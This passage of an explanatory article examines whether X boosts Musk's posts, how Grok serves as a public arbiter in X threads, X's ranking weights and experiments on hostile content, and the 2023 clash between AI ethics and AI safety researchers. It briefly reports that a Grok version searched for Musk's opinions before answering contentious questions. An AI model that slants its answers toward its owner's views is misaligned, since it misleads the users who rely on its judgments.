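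The next month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. Bove noted at the time that he was reportedly also recruiting people to build a rival to ChatGPT. He registered a new company, xAI, in Nevada that same month and announced it in July. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding mission, and supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. He has also repeatedly predicted that human-level AI is close.

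xAI then took over X on March 28, 2025, in a deal that valued the platform at $33 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI on February 2, 2026. The same man now controls an AI developer and the place where its rivals, their employees and its critics argue about it.

Musk's warnings about AI can't have begun as marketing for xAI, because he made them nine years before it existed. He explained in 2023 that he would pause AI if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic and he would rather help build it well. Many employees of other AI companies reason the same way. The pause would also have given a newcomer time to catch up, and a lawsuit against OpenAI can help a competitor whether or not the suit has merit. Because sincere fear and commercial interest would often lead him to post the same things, his posts alone can't show which one motivates him.

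### Does X boost Musk's posts?

In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of favouring OpenAI in its App Store. Sam Altman replied on X that he had heard Musk manipulated the platform to help his own companies and hurt competitors. Musk called him a liar and pointed out that Altman's post had three million views, more than many of Musk's own posts received. Altman asked Musk to swear that he had never ordered changes to X for those purposes.

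The best evidence that Twitter boosted Musk's posts dates from February 2023. Press reports said that about 80 engineers had worked to raise the reach of his posts after one of his Super Bowl tweets did worse than President Biden's. Musk called the reports false, though he had announced that week that Twitter was revising its ranking software. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* found that his view counts rose far above their normal range from February 13 to 16, while Biden's did not. The share of viewers who liked or shared Musk's posts stayed the same, though it should have risen if the posts had simply become more interesting. So Twitter did show his posts to many more people for a few days, but who ordered this and why remain in dispute.

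Efstratiou and colleagues studied feeds from February 11 to 27, a period that includes those four days. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The US president's official account reached 74 in the chronological feed and 68 in the ranked one. It is unclear how much of Musk's advantage lasted beyond that week.

Accounts that Musk answered or reposted also gained about four extra people per thousand users on average. In the sample, he had answered or reposted 99 right-leaning accounts, twice as many as expected by chance, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. His attention may have increased their reach, or he may have noticed accounts that were already rising.

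The evidence from 2024 is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), who openly criticize Musk's power over public debate, compared his account with those of other prominent political figures. After he endorsed Trump on July 13, views of his posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the others. His posts therefore got about 50% more views than they would have if views had grown at the others' rate. But he had also become a news story and one of the campaign's main donors, which would attract readers even if X's algorithm did not favor him. Graham and Andrejevic concede that nobody outside X can confirm a deliberate boost.

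None of these studies covered posts about AI, so they can't show whether X holds competitors back, as Altman charges, or whether Musk's warnings about AI spread further than other people's. An experiment that Graham describes has since found that X's ranked feed can shift users' political opinions, so the order of posts matters even if no one has deliberately biased it.

### Grok as referee

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a reply and get a public answer. People do this during arguments to check a claim or have Grok declare a winner. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads between March and early October 2025. They searched for Grok's replies in six-hour windows, usually took up to 300 conversations from each, and then collected the earlier posts in each thread.

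The most common topics were mostly political and included Nigerian elections, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible. Grok gave one "a narrow edge", and another user responded that anyone who could not appreciate this was an enemy of the nation. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that people use Grok as an authoritative arbiter. They base this on the topics and on reading examples, and do not report how many requests asked for a ruling.

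People who called on Grok did not necessarily reward its answers. Leaving out the post that opened each thread, human posts received 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies on average, compared with 38.8 and 2.55 for Grok's. Some threads are far more popular than others, so the researchers also fitted a model that gives every thread its own baseline. Within the same thread, Grok got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people did. (The model uses logarithms, and its coefficient for replies, −0.470, converts to e^−0.470 ≈ 0.625, or 62.5% of the human figure.)

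Migliarini and colleagues take the fewer replies to Grok as a sign of low status: people use it as a tool but don't treat it as a participant. Fewer replies could also mean that Grok's answer had settled the matter, or that people see little point in arguing with a machine. Grok's posts drew slightly more quote posts than human ones (0.68 on average, compared with 0.55), possibly because people were sharing favourable verdicts with their own followers. The sample leaves out requests Grok never answered and may overrepresent heated threads. The study also doesn't measure how Grok handles disputes about AI, in which its maker is involved.

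Grok's answers do not always favor its owner. In one GrokSet thread about X blocking opposition accounts in Turkey, it wrote that the company's compliance "aligns with Erdogan's censorship goals". But how independent its answers are depends on xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and xAI said it had changed the instructions to stop this. The following month, when people asked Grok who was right in the quarrel over Apple, its answer favored Altman and mentioned the 2023 reports that Musk had ordered a boost for his own posts. Musk replied that Grok gave too much credit to the established press and that xAI was working on the problem.

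## What experiments show about the posts X promotes

X's ranking could promote tribal posts even if nobody at the company wants it to. The For You feed orders posts by how likely each reader is to react to them, and people often react to hostility. Researchers found that in early 2023 Twitter's ranked feed showed users more hostile posts about party politics. They agree less on how such posts affect readers.

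### The ranking formula

For each reader and each candidate post, the software estimates the probability of several reactions, such as a like, a reply or a report. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability)

Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the software learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, while the company sets the weights. Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula. Engineers adjust the weights often and store them outside the code released in March 2023, so Twitter had to publish them separately, and it soon revised them. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, cites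 an early reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. An April 2023 table reproduced by the software vendor PostEverywhere gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

Suppose the software estimates that a reader has a 5% chance of liking a careful post about an AI test and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two reactions, with a like weighted at 0.5 and any reply, furious or grateful, at 13.5, the post scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.16. Suppose the same reader has a 3% chance of liking a taunt aimed at the other camp and a 4% chance of replying to it. The taunt scores 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.555, about three and a half times as much, although the reader is less likely to like it.

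But the formula also penalised negative feedback such as "not interested" (−74) and reports (−369). The taunt would lose its whole lead if it were just over half a percentage point more likely than the careful post to draw negative feedback. So the 2023 weights favoured posts that people argue with but don't dismiss or report, which might well include attacks on people the reader already dislikes.

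A score is also not a measure of reach. The 2023 code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but Narayanan warns that their posts might gain less reach than that or more, since reach depends on how users respond. (Efstratiou and colleagues had found no gain.)

### What the 2026 releases changed

When X published a new version of its code in January 2026, Social Media Today pointed out that the company had not kept the 2023 version up to date. Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the new ranking model adapts the design of Grok-1, an xAI language model, and Musk promised an update every four weeks. The old system used hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The new one relies mostly on a single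 model that learns what matters from users' behaviour.

That makes bias harder to find by reading the code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that the model has learned to favor whatever draws attention, and that populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of it with insults and emotional content. The argument is plausible, but it rests on what the institute expects such a model to learn, not on a test of it.

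According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"), X added the weights it actually uses on August 13, 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The table compares some of the weights with those of 2023.

| Predicted reaction | April 2023 | August 2026 |
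|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 if reader and author follow each other |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback in general) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights, the careful post in the example scores 0.075 and the taunt 0.215. The taunt still wins by nearly three to one, but a difference of about a third of a percentage point in the chance of "not interested" would now cancel its lead. Between people who follow each other, the higher reply weight raises the scores to 0.225 and 0.815. (It applies only to original posts, not to replies or reposts.)

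*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular reader will do something, such as like or report a post, not the number of people who have done it. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim many people repeated after the weights came out. The figure comes from dividing 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to make any difference. A group that reports a post together doesn't subtract 234 points with each report, though its reports could affect the post in other ways, such as through moderation.

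X also multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. Original posts from followed accounts keep their full score. This affects corrections, because people often write them as replies. If Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, explains under her own thread that the agent had orders to free disk space, the explanation gets a lower score in her followers' feeds. Strangers won't see it in For You at all if Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, is right that the only posts the feed shows from accounts people don't follow are original ones.

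Mick goes through each release using Anthropic's Claude. By his account, the score for a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026, and the score for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and its documentation says they get no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. He also reports that once X labels a post as insulting someone, the post no longer reaches the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. If these rules work as described, they would limit the spread of the crudest attacks, but a joke like the one about Ana might not count as an insult.

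In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with too many posts from accounts users don't follow, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). Researchers can't detect such faults from the weights, or tell which posts readers end up seeing, so they have had to collect the feeds themselves.

### Does the ranked feed contain more hostility?

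Researchers had linked hostile language to engagement well before they could test the feed. William Brady and colleagues found in 2017 that posts combining moral and emotional language spread further on Twitter. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2021 that animosity toward the political out-group drove engagement. That same year, Brady and colleagues also argued that people learn to express more outrage when others reward them for it.

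Attempts to replicate the work on moral language gave mixed results. The early studies also did not account for whom people follow. If users choose to follow angry accounts, angry posts will get more likes even in an unranked feed.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study designed to separate the software's choices from the users' own. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users between February 11 and 27, 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and covered the screen so the person didn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants both sets, mixed in random order. For each post, participants judged the author's emotions and their own, and said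 whether they wanted to see posts like it. If a post was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility toward a political out-group and how it made them feel about each side.

Posts in the ranked feed expressed more out-group animosity than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much posts in the chronological feed typically varied, and researchers usually call a difference of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Ranked posts were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other political side by 0.17 standard deviations and slightly better about their own by 0.08. Because readers can misjudge an author's emotions, the researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the posts, and the results were similar.

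Users valued the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations, although they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. So time spent can be a poor guide to what people want, at least for political posts.

Asking users what they want would not necessarily make the feed more civil toward opponents, though. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the posts each participant said they valued most. It contained less anger and animosity, but almost all the drop came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer posts came from that side. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil posts by opponents.

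The study sampled ten posts from each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study period included the four days in February when view counts on Musk's posts jumped. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an AI safety research group, funded the study, but the research concerned party politics, not AI.

More recent work has found similar results. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues. They surveyed each person about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in the person's Following and For You feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You than posts that matched them. Epstein and colleagues think this happens because people engage more with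 posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats that engagement as a sign of interest. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported that the effect is greater for Democrats.

### Seven weeks in a different feed

A feed may contain more hostile posts without changing anyone's mind. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested whether the feed does change minds. The researchers randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on for people who had not used it and switching it off for people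 who had.

Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions:

- 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
- 40.9% did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%.
- They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime.

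Views shifted by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events combined. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, since Democrats' views barely changed.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinion back. A small sample doesn't explain this, since about three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain it. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already have followed such accounts and kept seeing their posts after the switch. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently because they differed from the rest in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger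 wish for control.

Participants' browsers also recorded what each feed contained. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one had 27.4% more posts from political activists, 21.5% more from entertainment accounts and 58.1% fewer from news organizations. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common and liberal ones 3.1% more common. The researchers sorted posts by political leaning and type of account but not by tone, so these figures don't show whether the ranked feed favoured abusive activists over polite ones.

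In the experiment, switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other side. Users moved toward conservative positions but did not become measurably more hostile to the other party.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect on such feelings in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025. They changed the position of hostile posts within For You instead of comparing whole feeds. Their participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. After three days with the feed unchanged, participants spent seven days with a browser extension that rearranged it as they scrolled.

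A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post with at least four counted as hostile. At the start, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched participants' politics. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

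Piccardi and colleagues asked people to rate their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In one experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a separate experiment, people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Both estimates are uncertain, but the effects went in opposite directions, as expected, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

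During the experiment, people also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points higher when they saw more. Sadness changed in the same directions. Neither effect was detectable in the survey after the experiment.

### Where the results conflict

The experiments conflict most clearly on affective polarization. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts changed their feelings toward the other party within a week, while seven weeks in a different feed did not. The size of the change in exposure may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas the ranked feed that Milli and colleagues studied was only moderately more hostile than the chronological one. However, the experiment that added hostile posts raised exposure by only 23% and had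 just as large an effect as the 91% cut. If the effect were proportional to the change in exposure, the cut should have had about four times the effect.

A better explanation may be that switching feeds changes many things at once. The ranked feed of 2023 had more activists and entertainment but less news, and some of these changes could cancel out the effect of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, kept most of the feed as it was. They also ran their experiment during the summer of an election year and chose people whose feeds already included politics. Timing may matter too, because Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to each post, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people during the experiment and the day after. Gauthier and colleagues measured feelings after seven weeks, when people may have got used to a new feed. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020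 also found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no effect on polarization.

Together, the studies give good evidence that hostile posts can make people feel colder toward the other party for a while, but they do not show that X's own ranking has that effect overall, once everything else it changes is taken into account.

The studies also disagree about whether hostility increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. Hiding the hostile posts had no clear effect on how often people liked or reposted things, or on how long they spent on X. If that is right, X could reduce hostility without losing much engagement, and people who post have less to gain from hostility than critics assume. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier work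 on out-group language, or with the much greater anger that Milli and colleagues found in ranked political posts. Replies may explain part of the difference. X's ranking gave them far more weight than likes and reposts in 2023, and a post can draw many angry replies from people who would never like it.

### Would the same happen with posts about AI?

None of the three experiments tested posts about AI. Their results could apply to such posts only if arguments about AI resemble arguments between Democrats and Republicans in several ways.

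For X's software to promote hostile posts about AI over others, those posts would have to draw more of the reactions that raise a post's score. This seems likely for jokes and accusations that invite a quick answer. But people who argue about AI also reply to technical claims, sometimes at length, so a careful thread that starts a long discussion could score well too. Since at least August 2026, the formula has given extra weight to replies between people who follow each other, as many AI researchers do, which could promote both real discussion and feuds among them.

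For the findings to apply to the AI debate, readers would also have to see its camps as sides. Most Americans can say which party they prefer, and the experiments measured feelings toward the other one. Few people belong to an AI camp, and the camps don't form two opposing teams. Someone with no camp might see an attack on "doomers" as a quarrel among strangers and scroll past. The findings should apply best to committed participants, who know whom a post is attacking.

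For these results to apply to the AI debate, its audience would also have to react roughly as the participants did. Milli and colleagues used online crowd workers, and the other two teams recruited from survey panels. Many readers of posts about AI are researchers, journalists or employees of AI companies. Professional knowledge might make them harder to mislead, but a career or a stake in a company could give them more reason to take sides.

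Finally, the software would have to behave as it did when the researchers tested it. X has since replaced the ranking model and cut the weight of replies relative to likes. The study by Epstein and colleagues suggests that For You still favours posts that provoke people, but it compared posts with users' personal values and did not test how the posts affected those users.

Researchers could directly test which posts X promotes in the AI debate by repeating the Milli study with people who follow accounts from several AI camps. They would need to ask whether each post attacks a camp, whether the reader belongs to that camp, and whether the post taught the reader anything about AI.

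## The 2023 pause letter and the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023, AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates fell out on Twitter over an open letter that asked for outsiders to have more control over AI companies, which both groups want. Gebru had already been arguing with longtermists for more than a year, but this quarrel involved far more people and spread the idea that those who worry about AI belong to two hostile camps.

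### The letter and its false signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to take at least a six-month break from training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Its reasons included propaganda and lost jobs, as well as "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including early ones from Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

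Some of the early signatures were fake. Sam Altman, whose own company the letter asked to stop work, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list, but Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed to Pirate Wires that neither signature was real. Yann LeCun had not signed either. On LessWrong, where many safety advocates write, commenters noticed an entry for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China", and one offered to help check the emails of prominent signatories. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and said it had since verified the names at the top.

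### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

The letter's opening sentence says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. To support it, the institute's first citation was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. On March 30 Gebru objected on Twitter that the paper describes the very claim that language models have such intelligence as one of the biggest harms. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she wrote, in a post that ForkLog reproduced.

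In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". But Gebru rejected that sentence, so his answer does not address her complaint. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

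Emily Bender, another author of the paper, argued directly with Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy. She and her co-authors had called the institute "a longtermist operation". Brakel denied this in a three-part reply, and Bender challenged him to reveal his funders and to "stop publishing alarmist open letters that are dripping with xrisk-style AI hype". The political scientist Josh Gellers recounts the exchange in *Open Letter, Closed Minds* (2023).

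Her question about money was reasonable. Musk's foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. A pause could be a good or bad idea regardless of the funding or the philosophy, but by this point Bender and Brakel were arguing mainly about what kind of organization Brakel worked for.

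Both sides published longer statements on March 31, and these had more in common than the tweets did. The paper's authors listed exploited workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media and the concentration of power as harms. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour among the harms it also wanted to prevent. The paper's authors agreed with some of the institute's proposed measures.

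The institute and its critics disagreed about what AI was likely to become. The institute assumed that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible "and sooner than many expected", but admitted that it might be wrong. Its critics thought talk of "powerful digital minds" was fearmongering that drew attention away from the companies. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever those companies build. They saw the race to build larger systems as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", which people could make differently.

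Gellers thought the ethics researchers supported the letter's aims and attacked it because they wanted the credit. He had a point that calling the institute longtermist does not refute its proposals. But the researchers had also disagreed with the letter on substance, rejecting its main premise and its priorities.

### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The statement omitted the citations and the call for a pause that had caused trouble in March. But this time the heads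 of the leading AI companies had signed, which made critics more suspicious.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, answered in a speech in Berlin the following week. She said there was "no evidence" that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*). She saw the warnings as an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance. *Nature* soon made a similar case in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

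### Each side's case

The ethics researchers argue that worrying about machines that might escape control takes regulators', journalists' and funders' limited time away from copyright, underpaid data workers and police use of faulty software. In their view, companies gain from this because nobody can sue them over a system that does not exist. Talk of extinction also makes their products sound extremely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. And it can lead to rules that cover only future systems, or that small competitors can't afford to follow. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since an academic who sincerely warns about extinction can help the companies without meaning to.

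In June 2023, Marc Andreessen made part of this argument for the opposite purpose. He warned that the regulation that safety advocates wanted could create a "cartel" of approved AI companies, and concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible.

Safety advocates reply that extinction is the one harm nobody can repair. They say developers should learn how to control systems more capable than people before building them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He argues that even a small chance of a big enough disaster deserves serious attention. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, for example, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths.

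Ethics researchers object that nobody has good evidence for the 1%, so the multiplication lets a guess outweigh every documented harm. This objection to the arithmetic is serious, but it doesn't show that the true chance is negligible, and much of the case for changing the subject works only if it is.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the diversion argument step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. The paper gives more weight to the complaint that executives resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves, which could distract from present harms.

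### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw no headlines, while others saw five about catastrophe, five about present harms or five about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

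The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
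| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction talk diverted concern, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many hypotheses they tested (adjusted P = 0.051). Only the rise of 0.18 remains significant after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall found in May. Its reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42, at least among people like its American participants. In June, every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

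So the experiments count against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are less relevant to the ethics researchers' main complaint, which is about scarce resources, because a survey participant can rate both dangers highly while a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and says that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

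In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains why warnings about extinction could either reduce or increase the attention paid to present harms. Suppose that legislators spend 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms and 20 on extinction. If the warnings raise extinction's share to half and the total stays at 100, present harms lose 30 hours. But if the warnings also lead legislators to double the total to 200 hours, present harms get 100, 20 more than before.

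Häggström cites a December 2023 LessWrong review by Erich Grunewald, who looked at various signs of attention and funding after the two public statements. AI ethics seems to have gained substantially over the rest of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain much of the gain, so the review can't show that talk of extinction helped. But the review does make it hard to argue that AI ethics lost attention in absolute terms, although the field may have gained less than it would have without that talk.

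### Why two camps are too few

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the picture of two opposing camps is a caricature that could come true if enough people believe it. It portrays ethics researchers as caring only about social harms and dismissing recent progress as hype, and safety advocates as caring only about extinction and treating it as a technical problem.

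According to Bristow and colleagues, even the usual labels mislead. Calling bias "near-term" and loss of control "long-term" makes people who study bias sound short-sighted and people who study loss of control sound far-sighted. But bias will be around for a long time, and many who study loss of control expect trouble within a decade. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction also leaves out someone the police arrest because of a biased program.

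The AI ethics and AI safety groups both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the danger. They support many of the same policies, and both fear that flaws built into AI now will be harder to remove later.

Bristow and colleagues trace many of the quarrels to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety advocates generally think that developers will eventually build systems nobody can control if progress continues, while ethics researchers generally think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. People who disagree about that will also disagree about how to spend money and which laws are proportionate. They may even doubt each other's good faith, because a warning can look like a sales pitch to someone who considers the danger impossible.

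Even if the two groups agreed on the odds, they would still be in dispute because they also tend to have different values. Safety advocates lean toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Ethics researchers also have more faith that developers could choose to act differently, whereas safety advocates often see developers as trapped in a race.

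Many people fit neither description. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the pause letter also cited, takes existential risk seriously but objected to the letter. She had argued that the AI of 2022 could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

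Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority rejects attempts to bring the groups together, but they give no figures. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, and thanked nobody by name because the subject was so sensitive. The missing references make parts of their account hard to check, and both omissions suggest that some people thought it risky to be seen taking part.

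They suggest that people say so publicly when they agree with the other side, and that the groups test disputed claims together. On X, a well-known person can act on the first suggestion just by posting, though they may lose some approval from followers.

### Was the hostility one-sided?

Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected each group to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". The safety advocates he talked to hardly ever objected to the ethics researchers' work, but they did object to being told that their own was harmful and should stop.

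He found only a few examples in the other direction, such as an "occasional snide remark" from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hinton had called the possibility of AI replacing humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of quoting Hinton without that addition.

Ethics researchers describe a different kind of hostility. In the complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected, safety advocates dismissed concerns about discrimination as "pet issues", ignored the expertise of people who had studied them for years, and gloated when the press began covering the risk of human extinction. Some ethics researchers' careers had also suffered because of their warnings, at companies that later professed concern about extinction. Their defenders add that safety advocates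 had closer ties to the big laboratories and more influence over them, so harsh tweets were one of the few means of influence ethics researchers had.

Both accounts can be true because they measure different things. Häggström looked for demands that the other side stop talking, and a group that already has the attention of governments has little reason to make them. It can ignore its critics, which leaves fewer quotations to find than insulting them would. Still, a lack of influence doesn't excuse cutting a quotation so that the person quoted seems not to care about discrimination.

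Häggström's essay ends by urging the two groups to unite, but it could also offend some ethics researchers. He suggests that some of them reject extinction risk because they see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and so struggle with a danger that threatens everyone equally. He calls this speculative. Critics who think the evidence for extinction is poor would probably dislike having their opinion attributed to their politics.

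### Cooperation and contempt since 2023

The two groups' concerns soon appeared together in some public campaigns. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, jointly proposed three US policies to address both present harms and future threats. Bristow and colleagues also point to broad open letters on non-consensual deepfakes, on including general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, and on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. People can sign such letters without agreeing about extinction because the requests are specific.

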